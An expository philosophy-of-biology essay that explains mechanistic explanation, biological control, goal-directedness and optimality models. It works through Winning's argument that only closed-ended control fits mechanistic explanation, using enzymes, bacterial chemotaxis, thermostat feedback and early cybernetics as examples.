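# Explaining Goal-Directed Behaviour Without Goals in the Controller

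## What mechanistic explanation, control, goals and optimality mean

Biologists often explain how a living thing works by saying that one part of it controls another. For example, the enzyme phosphofructokinase helps control how fast a cell uses glucose. It acts early in glycolysis, the chain of reactions that breaks glucose down and captures some of the energy in a molecule called ATP. When ATP is plentiful, the enzyme works slowly and the cell saves its glucose. When ATP runs short and its breakdown products build up, the enzyme speeds up. This meets the cell's needs, but biologists can't explain it by saying that the enzyme knows what the cell needs, or that it slows down because slowing down is best. The enzyme slows down because ATP binds to it at a site apart from the one where the reaction takes place, which changes the enzyme's shape so that it catalyses the reaction less readily.

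Bacteria, wasps, rats and trained neural networks reliably reach certain ends, often in a way that looks close to the best available, and scientists describe some part of each as controlling its behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether causes alone can explain such behaviour, or whether to speak of control is already to appeal to a purpose. They disagree partly because "mechanism", "control", "goal" and "optimal" each have more than one use.

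### Mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation explains what a system does by describing its parts, their operations and their organisation. The philosophers who developed this idea from the 1990s on, mostly through case studies in biology, are called New Mechanists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives several of their definitions. Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism in 1996 as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts interacting according to direct causal laws. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism in 2005 as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.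 Many New Mechanists have since settled on a less specific definition, called "minimal mechanism", in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities, interactions and organisation are responsible for that phenomenon.

The thinner definition leaves out regularity, so it covers a mechanism that works only once. It also leaves out Bechtel and Abrahamsen's "function", which matters more here because some mechanisms, such as the greenhouse effect, serve no purpose. Sunlight, mostly visible and ultraviolet, passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, which radiates the heat back as infrared. Carbon dioxide and other gases absorb infrared, so the heat can't easily escape. This explains the warming by parts, operations and arrangement, without giving it a purpose.

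A mechanism differs from a heap because the arrangement of its parts matters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains in any order, with a mantle clock, whose parts can't swap places. It also distinguishes two senses of "why". One asks how a thing works, which we answer by looking inside it, and the other asks how it came to exist, which we answer by looking at its history. Both questions have causal answers. For phosphofructokinase, the first answer is the binding site, and the second is the evolution of cells that had such a site.

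A teleological explanation appeals instead to the end or purpose that something serves. Fulda argues in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that when a system acts to reach a goal, then, other things equal, it would have taken a different action if reaching the goal had required that action, and it would have changed its action to suit a different goal. For example, if a gazelle chased by a cheetah had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left. A causal explanation supports the simpler claim that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Fulda holds that both kinds of explanation can be true of the same chase and that neither makes the other redundant.

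Phosphofructokinase fits the teleological pattern badly. If a cell with plenty of ATP were in an unusual condition where it would do better to burn glucose, ATP would still bind to the enzyme and slow it.

### Control and production

Early New Mechanist writing dealt mostly with production, such as how a cell makes a protein when it has the materials and energy. But a cell can't run all its reactions at full speed all the time. *Control Mechanisms* (Bich and Bechtel, 2022) therefore distinguishes production mechanisms, which make and repair the cell's parts and supply its energy, from control mechanisms, which change how other mechanisms run.

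The distinction is hard to state in causal terms. Jason Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* (2021) explains why. Every operation responds to some condition, so any operation could be called a detection, any effect of it a signal, and anything the signal causes control. To solve this problem, Winning starts from a criterion that Donald MacKay proposed in a 1964 essay on cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. On this criterion, the input to a control system determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. At least part of the input's energy goes into altering the structure through which the output draws on its own energy supply. For example, a driver's foot on the accelerator moves a valve, while the energy that moves the car comes from the fuel.

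Winning reads the criterion more strictly than MacKay's "all" requires. Winning requires the signal to make a large qualitative difference while supplying a disproportionately small share of the energy or other resources. ATP meets the criterion on either reading, because its binding adds almost nothing to the energy that glucose yields but changes how fast the cell releases that energy.

Energy alone doesn't define control, though. A dropped match can start a forest fire with hardly any energy, but nobody would say that the match controls the fire. Winning also requires a systematic relation between the condition the controller detects and its effect on the controlled process. This is the input–output relation, the rule that gives the controller's output for each input. Winning calls control closed-ended if that relation is fully specified, and open-ended if we credit the controller with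 choosing the appropriate output because it is appropriate.

In a 2018 paper that Bich and Bechtel build on, Winning and Bechtel use the concept of a constraint, which comes from physics, to explain how a little energy can steer a lot. A constraint limits how things can move, and so makes possible what would not otherwise happen. A pipe stops water from spreading out, so the water reaches the far end. A skeleton stops limbs from bending in every direction, so muscles have something to pull on. Pipes and single bones are fixed constraints, while valves and joints are flexible ones, which can take different positions and so change the work that the mechanism does. A mechanism whose constraints are all fixed does the same thing whenever energy is available. A controller measures some condition and, in response, acts on the flexible constraints of another mechanism.

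Bich and Bechtel call the measuring part of a controller the sensor and the acting part the effector. In the simplest cases one molecule is both, because binding at the sensor end changes its shape at the effector end. Control in this sense is broader than feedback, in which a system measures a variable and acts to bring that same variable towards some value. Bich and Bechtel also want a controller's components to operate independently of the metabolism they regulate, since otherwise the state of the metabolism would determine what the controller does. By that standard phosphofructokinase looks like a marginal controller, because it catalyses a step in the pathway it regulates, and ATP is both a raw material for its reaction and what it measures.

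Nothing in this account guarantees that a controller does anything useful. Bich and Bechtel point out that, in principle, any measurement could be coupled with any action. A cell could carry an enzyme that sped up when ATP was plentiful, but the cell would waste glucose. Natural selection tends to favour couplings that help the organism maintain itself, as does learning in animals that learn. So the causal explanation of why phosphofructokinase does what the cell needs lies mostly in the history of the lineage. The enzyme's own workings explain only why it slows down when ATP binds.

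### Goal-directed behaviour

Goal-directed behaviour reaches the same end from different starting points and after disturbances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two marks of it, plasticity and persistence, which Okasha (2022) discusses at length in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. A system is plastic if it can reach the end by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent if compensating changes inside it keep it on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. The kidneys pass more water when a person drinks a great deal and retain more when the person sweats heavily. Fulda defines the terms slightly differently, using "persistence" for holding to one trajectory despite a disturbance and "plasticity" for changing trajectory to allow for it. Both properties can come in degrees,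 and Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness itself as a matter of degree, with at least two partly independent components.

The definition includes some odd cases, such as a marble in a bowl. Released anywhere on the side, the marble ends up at the bottom, and if nudged, it rolls back. Nagel did not want to count the marble, so he added a requirement meant to exclude whatever simply follows from physical law, but Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure. In Okasha's judgement, no single definition of this type has managed to exclude the marble, identify which of a process's many results is its goal, and allow for a goal that is never reached, as when a salmon swims home to a stream that has dried up. The marble is only a minor problem for a discussion of control, because nothing in the bowl detects a condition and adjusts another process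 in response. Identifying which result is the goal is a more serious problem, since it arises even for systems that have controllers.

Persistence and plasticity also do not specify a system's internal structure. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early statement of the cybernetic view, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) chose to classify behaviour by an object's output and the relation of that output to its input, and acknowledged that this method leaves out the object's internal structure. Systems that are very different inside can therefore show the same persistence and plasticity. A cheetah hunts with eyes and a brain, and an amoeba hunts single-celled prey by following chemicals, yet both change course when the prey does.

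The hunting spider *Portia* shows how easily an observer can misjudge the mechanism behind a behaviour. It will take a long detour to reach its prey, even when the route puts the prey out of sight, and it appears to scan the terrain before setting off, as if planning. On Louise Barrett's account, which Okasha follows, experiments have revealed that the spider instead uses a rule of thumb. At each moment it chooses its direction by whether it sees horizontal lines, and in its normal surroundings this is enough to bring it to the prey.

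### Optimality models

An optimality model derives what a system would do if it did as well as possible by some measure. It consists of a set of options, a measure of success, and constraints that determine which options are possible and what each leads to. These constraints are assumptions in the model and need not be physical structures like valves. If W(x) is the success of option x, the model picks out a possible option x* for which W(x*) is at least as great as W(x) for every other possible option.

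Suppose a bird cracks shellfish by dropping them on rocks. Its options are the heights it can drop from. The measure of success is how little it climbs for each shell it opens. The constraint is how easily shells break, given by the chance p(h) that a drop from height h will break one. If earlier drops don't affect this chance, the bird needs 1/p(h) drops on average, and so climbs an average of h/p(h) metres per shell. If the chance is 10 per cent at two metres, 50 per cent at five and 60 per cent at ten, the average climb is 20 metres, 10 metres and about 17 metres respectively, so five metres is the best of the three heights.

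The result depends on the measure. If gulls steal shells between drops, the bird might do better to make as few drops as possible. Ten metres is then the better height, because it requires an average of 1.7 drops rather than two.

This arithmetic does not describe how a bird comes to drop shells from a particular height. If birds of this kind do drop shells from five metres, they may have tried several heights, copied their neighbours, or inherited a tendency to let go at about that height. The model fits all three possibilities equally well. Winning accepts optimality models as a perfectly valid way to reason about living things, but classes the explanations they give as teleological. Ross, in *Explanation in Biology* (2024), classes them as non-causal, mathematical explanations. Neither classification treats the model as describing a mechanism.

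### Three places where a goal might be

A goal may be represented in the controller, meaning that an internal state stands for an outcome and guides behaviour because it stands for that outcome. Okasha describes one way this could work, in which the system compares the represented goal with its actual state and changes its actual state to match. The representation need not be conscious.

A system's causal structure can also move it towards an end that nothing inside the system represents. Phosphofructokinase seems to be an example. A cell's ATP tends to recover after a shortage because of how the enzyme's shape depends on what binds to it, and we can explain the recovery without finding a part that represents the right amount of ATP.

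A goal may also exist only in somebody's description, or in the history of selection. Evolutionary biologists will say that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha interprets this as an explanation of why selection favoured the behaviour, which leaves open what happens inside the rat. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, can also be useful whatever the system is like inside. Dennett sees no sharp line between having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them, so he would resist sharply separating goals that are represented from goals that are only ascribed.

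The end that a causal structure serves can differ from the end that selection favoured. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which one can check with artificial lamps, and that its function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like escape from predators. On both accounts, the plankton respond to light, but selection favoured them for something that correlates with light.

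Philosophers disagree about whether a system has a goal when its structure leads to an end that nothing in the system represents. Okasha doubts that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world unless the systems that show it share some internal feature, and thinks the most promising candidate is an inner representation of the end. Without a shared feature, people may simply be projecting goals onto nature. Fulda doesn't require mental representation, and ascribes goals to organisms based on their persistence and plasticity. Fulda would therefore say that an amoeba chasing its prey has a goal, whereas for Okasha that would depend on what biologists find inside the amoeba.

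## Winning's argument that only closed-ended control is mechanistic

Jason Winning first gave this argument in a talk to the Philosophy of Science Association in 2021. The journal *Biological Theory* published it in June 2026, in an issue of essays honouring William Bechtel, who chaired the committee for Winning's 2019 dissertation, *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*. In the Konrad Lorenz Institute's announcement, *Biological Theory's June issue is out* (2026), the article has the same title as the talk, except that "vs." is spelled out as "Versus".

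In the 2021 version, Winning starts from the worry that the word "control" seems to imply a purpose, whereas mechanistic explanations are attractive partly because they need no designer or purpose. For example, a textbook on physiological control systems defines a control system as components that can be made to achieve a "desired response". So a biologist who says that one protein controls another may no longer be giving a mechanistic explanation.

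Winning thinks biologists need the concept of control, so they can't avoid the worry by never mentioning it. An electric fan doesn't need control because it runs through the same steps whenever someone switches it on, and people build, adjust and mend it. An organism has to build and mend itself while its surroundings change, so some of its parts must adjust others. According to Bich and Bechtel, theorists who study how organisms maintain themselves were long reluctant to talk about mechanisms, which seemed too rigid to explain self-maintenance. Including control in mechanisms answers that objection, provided that control can itself be mechanistic.

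### Two objections to including control

The "black box" objection starts from the fact that a controller has its own parts. If a model describes those parts and what each one does, they already account for everything the controller does, and adding the controller counts the same causes twice. If the model leaves the parts out and says only that something "controls" the process, it seems to leave the control unexplained.

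Winning bases the second half of this objection on Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). Craver calls words such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode" and "represent" filler terms, because scientists often use them to mark a step in a mechanism without saying what happens there. He thinks a filler term is harmless if everyone remembers that it marks a gap, or if scientists can replace it with something they already understand, as they can with "coding" in DNA. It does harm when people forget the gap and believe they understand the step. The objector says that "control" is a filler term, and that a complete explanation would replace it with the details.

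Winning replies that completeness is relative to a level. On the view Glennan (2017) defends in *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, a mechanistic explanation needs to be complete only "at a single level of the mechanism". A mechanic explaining how a car moves can mention the fuel pump without describing the motor and valves inside it, let alone their elementary particles. The same point deals with the double counting, though Winning doesn't spell this out. An explanation at one level includes the pump, an explanation at the next level down includes the motor and valves, and neither needs to include both.

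This shows that an explanation can include a controller without describing its insides, but not that such an explanation is deep. Craver argues that explanations which leave out the underlying mechanism answer fewer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. A mechanic who knows only what the pump does can say what happens if it stops, but must know something about its insides to say why it fails on hot days.

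The other objection is that control is too complex. Stuart Kauffman wrote in 1971 that the processes a mechanistic explanation appeals to should be simple, meaning that we understand them well and combine them to explain something more complex. Control operations are more sophisticated than diffusion, for example, so perhaps they need explaining themselves. Winning responds by asking what would disqualify an operation. Complexity is a poor criterion, since Machamer, Darden and Craver's examples of acceptable operations include biosynthesis, which can take many steps and many enzymes.

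Winning bases a better criterion on a list, published by Craver in 2014, of things other than causes and mechanisms that might appear in explanations. The list includes final causes, norms, reasons, laws, symmetries and attractors (states that a system tends to settle into). Winning concludes that an explanation that depends on anything in the list is at best a hybrid of mechanistic explanation and something else. By this criterion, a control operation can be mechanistic however complicated it is, as long as the explanation of it doesn't depend on norms or purposes.

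### Fumarase and the tug-of-war

Winning illustrates the criterion with fumarase, an enzyme whose function is to react with fumaric acid as part of respiration, the process by which cells get energy from food. Suppose a biologist notices that fumarase matters to respiration and concludes that it does whatever would help respiration most. On this account, fumarase reacts with fumaric acid because that is the most helpful thing it can do, and it would react with some other molecule instead if that helped more.

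No biologist would believe this, because fumarase's behaviour, like phosphofructokinase's, depends on which molecules bind to it and not on what the cell needs. But Winning mainly objects to the form of the explanation. "Do whatever is best" can't be a mechanistic operation, because the explanation relies on "best", which is a normative word.

The biologist might instead say that fumarase helps to secure the goal of respiration. But this uses the end result to explain how the cell reached it, and a mechanistic explanation can use only what happens before the process finishes. The biologist could avoid this problem with time by saying that fumarase has a present ability to do whatever helps to secure that goal. But then the enzyme would have to select a means because it was appropriate, which requires something close to practical wisdom. Winning adopts Daniel Dennett's requirement that a mechanistic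 account treat behaviour as "tropistic", which means explaining it without reference to whether it suits a goal.

Some mechanisms have parts with goals. In a tug-of-war, every member of both teams wants to win, but Winning points out that we can still explain mechanistically why one team won by adding up the forces on the rope and ignoring what everyone wanted. This works only for some questions. If the losing team let go of the rope because one of them was hurt, the forces would explain why the rope moved but not why the team let go.

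Biologists can also use purposive words without relying on them. A biologist might ask how a cell generates the signal that it should divide. The answer will describe how the cell comes to release a certain molecule, and it doesn't require the molecule to carry a message about what should happen.

### The Weber's law module

Winning's main example is an invented dispute between two laboratories about how the bacterium *E. coli* finds its way towards chemicals that attract it (chemotaxis). Many sensory systems follow Weber's law, which means their sensitivity falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of the background. This lets our eyes work in both starlight and bright sun, which differ in brightness by a factor of about ten billion. Bacteria show a similar relation when they sense chemicals.

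The researchers at laboratory X want to include this in their mechanistic model. They identify a network of interacting proteins where the adjustment probably takes place, but they can't find out how the proteins do it. So they add the network to the model as a "Weber's law module". The researchers at laboratory Y object that the module adds nothing to anyone's understanding of chemotaxis unless laboratory X can describe the mechanism inside it.

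The researchers at X reply that Weber's law is well known to be an evolutionary optimisation. They infer that the module keeps the bacterium's sensitivity at the best level for the background concentration. From that concentration, they can work out the best sensitivity and then predict what the bacterium's flagella, the filaments it swims with, will do. They also claim that, because the module is part of their mechanism, these predictions are more robust than a generalisation from observed behaviour.

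Winning thinks that laboratory Y would be right to reject this reply and that real biologists wouldn't make it. Laboratory X has defined what the module does by what would be best for the bacterium, but nothing in a bacterium could process enough information to consider that.

The module can stay in the model if laboratory X describes it differently, for example by replacing "it optimises sensitivity" with "it adjusts sensitivity roughly by Weber's law". If the background concentration doubles, the Weber's law description predicts that sensitivity will fall by about half. The optimising description predicts that sensitivity will move to whatever is now best, which may also be about half its previous value. The two descriptions can agree like this over every condition the bacterium normally meets.

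As in the fumarase counterfactual, the two descriptions imply different behaviour when conditions change which sensitivity is best. Let W(s, b) be how well the bacterium does with sensitivity s at background b. On the first description, the module picks the s that maximizes W(s, b). Suppose researchers keep the bacteria somewhere unusual, where W is different and halving the sensitivity is a mistake. If the module picks a sensitivity because it is best, it will pick a new one, but if it just has a causal disposition to follow Weber's law, it will go on halving.

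The second description leaves the inside of the module blank, but Winning argues that it still adds information to the model about where in the cell the adjustment happens and where it comes in the order of operations. Researchers can test this information. If the module lies between the receptors and the flagella, for example, disabling it should change how the cell responds to a given signal from the receptors, and damage to the flagella should not affect the adjustment. Knowing only that bacteria follow Weber's law wouldn't support either prediction. This fits Woodward's view in *Mechanistic Explanation* that mechanistic explanations in biology combine information about what makes a difference to what with information about space and time.

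Laboratory Y's objection still has some force, because a reliable relation between inputs and outputs doesn't always explain anything. Craver's examples are roosters that crow before dawn and barometers that fall before storms. His test is whether changing the first thing changes the second. Interfering with a rooster's body clock doesn't make the sun rise. The Weber's law module would pass the test if altering its proteins altered how the bacteria swim.

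But Craver also points out that some relations pass this test without answering the main question. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from water into glass, and one can change that angle by changing the glass, but the law doesn't explain why light bends. In the same way, Laboratory Y is right that the module doesn't explain why it follows Weber's law, but wrong to say that it adds nothing to an explanation of navigation, because it can help to explain how a bacterium navigates over a wide range of concentrations.

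### The argument in steps

Under Winning's definition, closed-ended control has a fully specified input–output relation and a closed set of possible inputs and outputs, and it works in a well-understood, predictable way. The relation can be probabilistic, so long as the probabilities don't depend on anything normative. No such relation captures open-ended control, which tracks what is appropriate in any kind of circumstances. Winning says people usually mean open-ended control when they ask whether a human being is "in control" of something.

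Winning doesn't number the steps of the argument, but they come to roughly this:

1. In a mechanistic explanation, goals, norms and appropriateness can't do explanatory work unless the explanation also shows mechanistically how they come to guide what happens.
2. To explain a controller's output by open-ended control is to say that the controller gave that output because it was appropriate, and to take for granted its ability to select what is appropriate.
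3. So an explanation that relies on open-ended control is at least partly non-mechanistic.
4. To explain a controller's output by closed-ended control is to cite the detected condition and a fixed rule, neither of which need mention what is appropriate.
5. Nothing else about control, such as its complexity, keeps it out of a mechanistic explanation.
6. So control can do explanatory work in a purely mechanistic explanation if it is closed-ended, and only if it is.

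The first three steps seem nearly true by definition, since "purely mechanistic" more or less means that an explanation doesn't take a purpose for granted. The fourth and fifth steps add the claim that biologists can keep the whole ordinary notion of control without crediting any part with an unexplained sense of what is best. This is worth establishing because people have suspected control of bringing in purposes.

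The first step also has a problem, because Winning bases it on Craver's list, which excludes laws and attractors as well as norms. The acceptable description of the module mentions a law, and a feedback system that settles at one value seems to have an attractor. If the list excludes these as firmly as it excludes norms, it also excludes closed-ended control. The best reply is that "Weber's law" here only names the shape of a relation that certain proteins produce, and that the explanation lies in the proteins. Winning replies similarly about feedback, treating the system's tendency to move towards a value as a causal disposition.

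### Whether closed-endedness belongs to the part or the description

A deterministic part always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, so it has a fixed input–output relation, even if nobody could write it down. That would include a human brain, if brains are deterministic. If closed-endedness is a property of parts, then nothing deterministic has open-ended control, and the distinction doesn't separate anything. But if it is a property of descriptions, it seems a biologist could turn any teleological explanation into a mechanistic one by rewording it.

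Winning mostly treats open-ended control as a feature of how we describe a system. On this view, whether control can be part of a mechanistic explanation depends on how we understand the control operation, and treating a component as an open-ended controller means making a normative claim about it. But Winning also says that a bacterium couldn't contain a controller that considers what is optimal, which is a claim about bacteria rather than about how we describe them.

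The best way to combine the two, which goes a little beyond what Winning wrote, is to say that the distinction is between descriptions and that the facts determine which description is true. We can't freely swap one description for the other, because "it does what is best" and "it follows this rule" predict different behaviour in unusual cases.

An experiment by Daniel Povinelli, which Craver uses for another purpose, shows how one might test such predictions. Povinelli gave seven chimpanzees a clear tube with a peanut inside, a stick to push it out with, and a small trap in the floor of the tube. Three of them learned to push from the end further from the peanut, which kept it out of the trap. They might have chosen that end because it avoided the trap, or because they were following a rule about distance. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing,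 they still pushed from the far end. This suggests that they were following the rule, but it isn't conclusive, since the far end still worked and they had little reason to change.

A harder version of the problem is that "Pick the s that makes W(s, b) greatest" is a fully specified rule if W is fixed. Laboratory X could calculate the best sensitivity for each background and list the results in a table that doesn't mention optimality. The table would be a closed-ended description of the module, even though the researchers derived it by reasoning about what was optimal.

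Winning's account can accept this. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, and this one now depends on measurements of what the module does. Laboratory X's original explanation was teleological in claiming that the module gives these outputs because they are best, and in implying that it would give others if W changed. So full specification can't be the only difference between the two kinds of control. The word "because" matters at least as much, and Winning includes it when describing an open-ended controller as one that selects a means "because it is the appropriate means".

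### Controllers that learn

Many learning systems are plainly mechanisms, yet a controller that learns changes how it responds to the same input over time, so it seems to have no fixed input–output relation. Winning doesn't discuss learning, but the best reply on Winning's behalf is to look for a fixed rule that governs how the controller's responses change.

Suppose a simple animal presses a lever with probability m whenever it sees one. After each press, m changes to m + 0.1(r − m), where r is 1 if the press brought a sweet taste and 0 if it didn't. If m starts at 0.2, one sweet taste raises it to 0.28 and a second raises it to about 0.35. A press that brings nothing then lowers it to about 0.32. The animal's response to the lever keeps changing under a fixed rule. If we count m as one of the inputs, the controller is closed-ended, and Winning already allows the output to be probabilistic.

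This works only if r is something the animal detects. If r meant "whether the press did the animal good", the rule would contain a norm and explain nothing mechanistically. The two differ with saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no food value. The animal in the example would learn to press for it just as readily as for sugar.

The reply is weaker for learners whose rule is enormous. A person meets kinds of situations that nobody could have listed in advance, so it is hard to say what the closed set of inputs would be. One could answer that sense organs have only so many possible states, and that the rule maps those states and the person's memory to what the person does. If so, a specification exists in principle, but nobody would understand it. Winning requires both that the relation be fully specified and that the control be well understood, and a complicated learner might meet only the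 first requirement. Only that requirement seems to matter for whether purposes explain the behaviour.

### Whether near-optimality is an accident

Winning says that, on the acceptable description, the closeness of the module's behaviour to the optimum is "an accidental feature of the module itself". This sounds wrong, because if bacteria that adjusted their sensitivity badly tended to die out, it is no accident that the survivors adjust it well. On one common view of biological function, which *Interactively Open Autonomy Unifies Two Approaches to Function* calls "etiological", a part even gets its function from the selection that produced it.

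The best reply is that selection explains why bacteria have such a module but not how it works, just as with phosphofructokinase. Two modules with the same proteins in the same arrangement would respond to every concentration in the same way, even if selection had produced one and luck the other. The main premise of this reply comes from Winning, who doesn't raise the objection but holds that mechanisms work as they do because of their present parts and organisation, and that historical properties don't belong in mechanistic explanations.

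Whether the fumarase counterfactual is true also depends on the timescale. If a different adjustment became better for *E. coli*, selection might well produce bacteria with a different module after many generations. So "it would do something else if that were better" may be roughly true of the lineage but false of the module in any one cell. Even the change in the lineage can be explained without a purpose. *Biological agency*, in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, argues that the evolution of complex feedback mechanisms by natural selection explains what some biologists have tried to explain by attributing a special kind of agency to organisms. "Incidental to how the module works" would have been better than "accidental".

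The other approach to function in *Interactively Open Autonomy* is the "organisational" view, on which a part's function is its present role in the organism's organisation. Adjusting the sensitivity well might then be part of the module's function, whatever the module's history. Winning replies to a closely related point, that a regular input–output relation might be enough by itself for a system to embody a norm. Even if that is true, Winning says, the norm can't explain anything in a purely mechanistic model. The module sets the sensitivity in the same way whether or not we add that this is what it ought to do.

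### Goals with a mechanism behind them

The exception in the first step of the argument makes Winning's conclusion less severe than it may sound. A mechanistic explanation can rely on guidance by goals if it includes the mechanistic details of how that guidance comes about.

A car's satellite navigation system is a good example, though not one of Winning's. It stores a map and a destination, adds up the expected travel times on different routes, and announces the first turn of the quickest. If a road on that route closes and the system receives the update, it announces a different turn, because the old one no longer begins the quickest route. So within its limits it passes the test that fumarase fails. Yet an engineer who says "it chose that turn because it was the quickest way to the station" can still explain the choice mechanistically, by saying which stored numbers the program compares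 and how the result determines the announcement. The phrase "chose that turn because it was the quickest way" is then like one of Craver's harmless filler terms.

The navigation system doesn't have open-ended control in Winning's sense, because it follows a fully specified rule and can't take account of anything its map and program leave out, such as a passenger who feels sick on winding roads. A human driver can, but nobody has explained how in comparable detail. If someone did, the driver would still be choosing roads for good reasons, but the explanation would no longer have to stop at "the driver did what was appropriate".

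## Whether the set-point of a thermostat or engine governor is a goal

A thermostat is much simpler than a satellite navigation system. It has no map and compares no routes, but its behaviour is goal-directed because it brings a room to roughly the same temperature from different starting temperatures and after disturbances. The temperature the room reaches can differ from the number somebody has set on the dial, which is a reason to doubt that this number is the thermostat's goal.

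### How a heated room settles

A thermostat works by negative feedback. It measures the temperature, compares it with a reference value (the set-point), and acts to reduce the difference, which engineers call the error. Many household thermostats only switch a heater on and off, but the arithmetic is easier for a heater whose power can vary.

Let T be the temperature of the room, Ts the set-point and To the temperature outside. In proportional control, the heater's power is K(Ts − T), where K is the number of watts it supplies per degree of error. The room loses heat through its walls at a rate of L(T − To). Suppose Ts is 20 °C, To is 0 °C, K is 400 watts per degree and L is 100 watts per degree.

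If the room starts at 10 °C, the heater supplies 4,000 watts and the walls lose 1,000, so the room warms quickly. At 14 °C the heater supplies 2,400 watts and the walls lose 1,400, so it warms more slowly. At 16 °C the heater supplies 1,600 watts and the walls lose the same amount, so the temperature stops changing. If sunshine then warms the room to 18 °C, the heater drops to 800 watts while the walls lose 1,800. When the sunshine stops, the room cools back to 16 °C.

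The room can't stay at 20 °C, because the error there would be zero and the heater would be off. In general, the room settles where K(Ts − T) = L(T − To), which gives

T = (K·Ts + L·To) / (K + L).

When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C. Raising K to 1,900 brings the room to 19 °C on the colder day, but no finite K brings it to 20 °C. A high K also makes the temperature swing if the sensor or heater is slow to respond, because the heater keeps heating after the room is warm enough.

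Integral control closes the gap by making the error determine how fast the heater's power P changes, according to the rule dP/dt = k(Ts − T). The power rises whenever the room is below 20 °C and falls whenever it is above, so it can stay constant only at exactly 20 °C. The rule has no term for the walls or the weather, but the heater ends up at the right power because P adds up all the past errors. If k is large, the room may swing above and below 20 °C before it settles, and a heater that can't supply enough power won't bring it to 20 °C. *E. coli* appears to use a chemical version of integral control when it adjusts its sensitivity.

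| | 0 °C outside | 10 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional control | 16 °C, using 1,600 watts | 18 °C, using 800 watts |
| Integral control | 20 °C, using 2,000 watts | 20 °C, using 1,000 watts |

Both devices have a set-point of 20 °C, but only one brings the room to that temperature. So a device's set-point can differ from the value its behaviour approaches. Someone who understands this and wants the room at 20 °C might set the proportional thermostat to 25 °C on the colder day, because that brings the room to exactly 20 °C.

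If a lamp keeps the sensor three degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the integral controller will hold the sensor at 20 °C and the room at 17 °C. We could call either temperature the goal, but we don't have to choose one to explain the heating, since Winning treats a feedback system's tendency to move towards a value as a causal disposition.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The idea that feedback is what makes behaviour purposeful comes from the 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

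The paper defines a goal as an end state that puts the object in "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Not every machine has one. A clock serves a purpose, but its movement doesn't head towards any particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. By contrast, the paper calls machines such as a torpedo that steers by signals from its target "intrinsically purposeful".

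Rosenblueth and colleagues then use "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that the error controls while the behaviour is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense, because it ends before signals from the frog could correct it. Yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they used "feedback" loosely here, since a signal from the frog starts the strike but doesn't guide it.

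A feedback machine that overcorrects can swing further and further to either side of its target. Wiener asked Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any patients had a similar problem with voluntary movements, and Rosenblueth replied that people with damage to the cerebellum often do. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. The 1943 paper therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. Researchers can test this claim about causes inside the body without first deciding what a purpose is.

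The paper's definition of purpose, by contrast, covers only outward behaviour, and the paper describes purposefulness so defined as "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this odd and considers three interpretations. The first is that the phrase means only that feedback is circular, whereas people usually think of causes as running in a line. The second is that talk of purpose describes behaviour without explaining it. Nahas thinks the third is most likely, that the paper assigns purpose and causation to different methods of study, one examining inputs and outputs and the other internal organisation. On that interpretation, calling a torpedo purposeful classifies its behaviour and leaves its mechanism for a separate investigation.

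The paper departs from this method when it calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact", because someone who lifts a glass selects the goal and not the individual muscle contractions. That sounds like a goal inside the person, which a definition based only on outward behaviour can't identify.

### Missing goals and too many goals

The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), and Israel Scheffler developed the criticism in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). One of their objections is that behaviour can be purposeful even when its goal doesn't exist. People have searched for the philosopher's stone, and a cat may wait beside an empty mousehole, though there is no stone or mouse to send them signals or for them to reach a correlation with.

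The 1943 paper's phrase "signals from the goal" suits a torpedo with a ship in front of it much better than it suits a thermostat. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 16 °C, the goal state does not yet exist, so it cannot send signals. The signals come from the room as it is, and the device compares them with a reference value. One could speak only of the reference value instead, but that would give up the attempt to define purpose without looking inside the device.

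The other objection is that the definition allows too many goals. A torpedo that homes in on engine noise reaches a definite correlation with the ship, but also with the ship's propeller, its crew and the sea beneath it. We can't tell from the torpedo's path which of these is the goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor in 1950, but broadened the definition further. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. The needle turns to the same direction from any starting position, but the Earth's magnetic field supplies both the energy and the direction. The compass, like the marble in a bowl, has no controller, so if its needle has a purpose, purpose doesn't require control.

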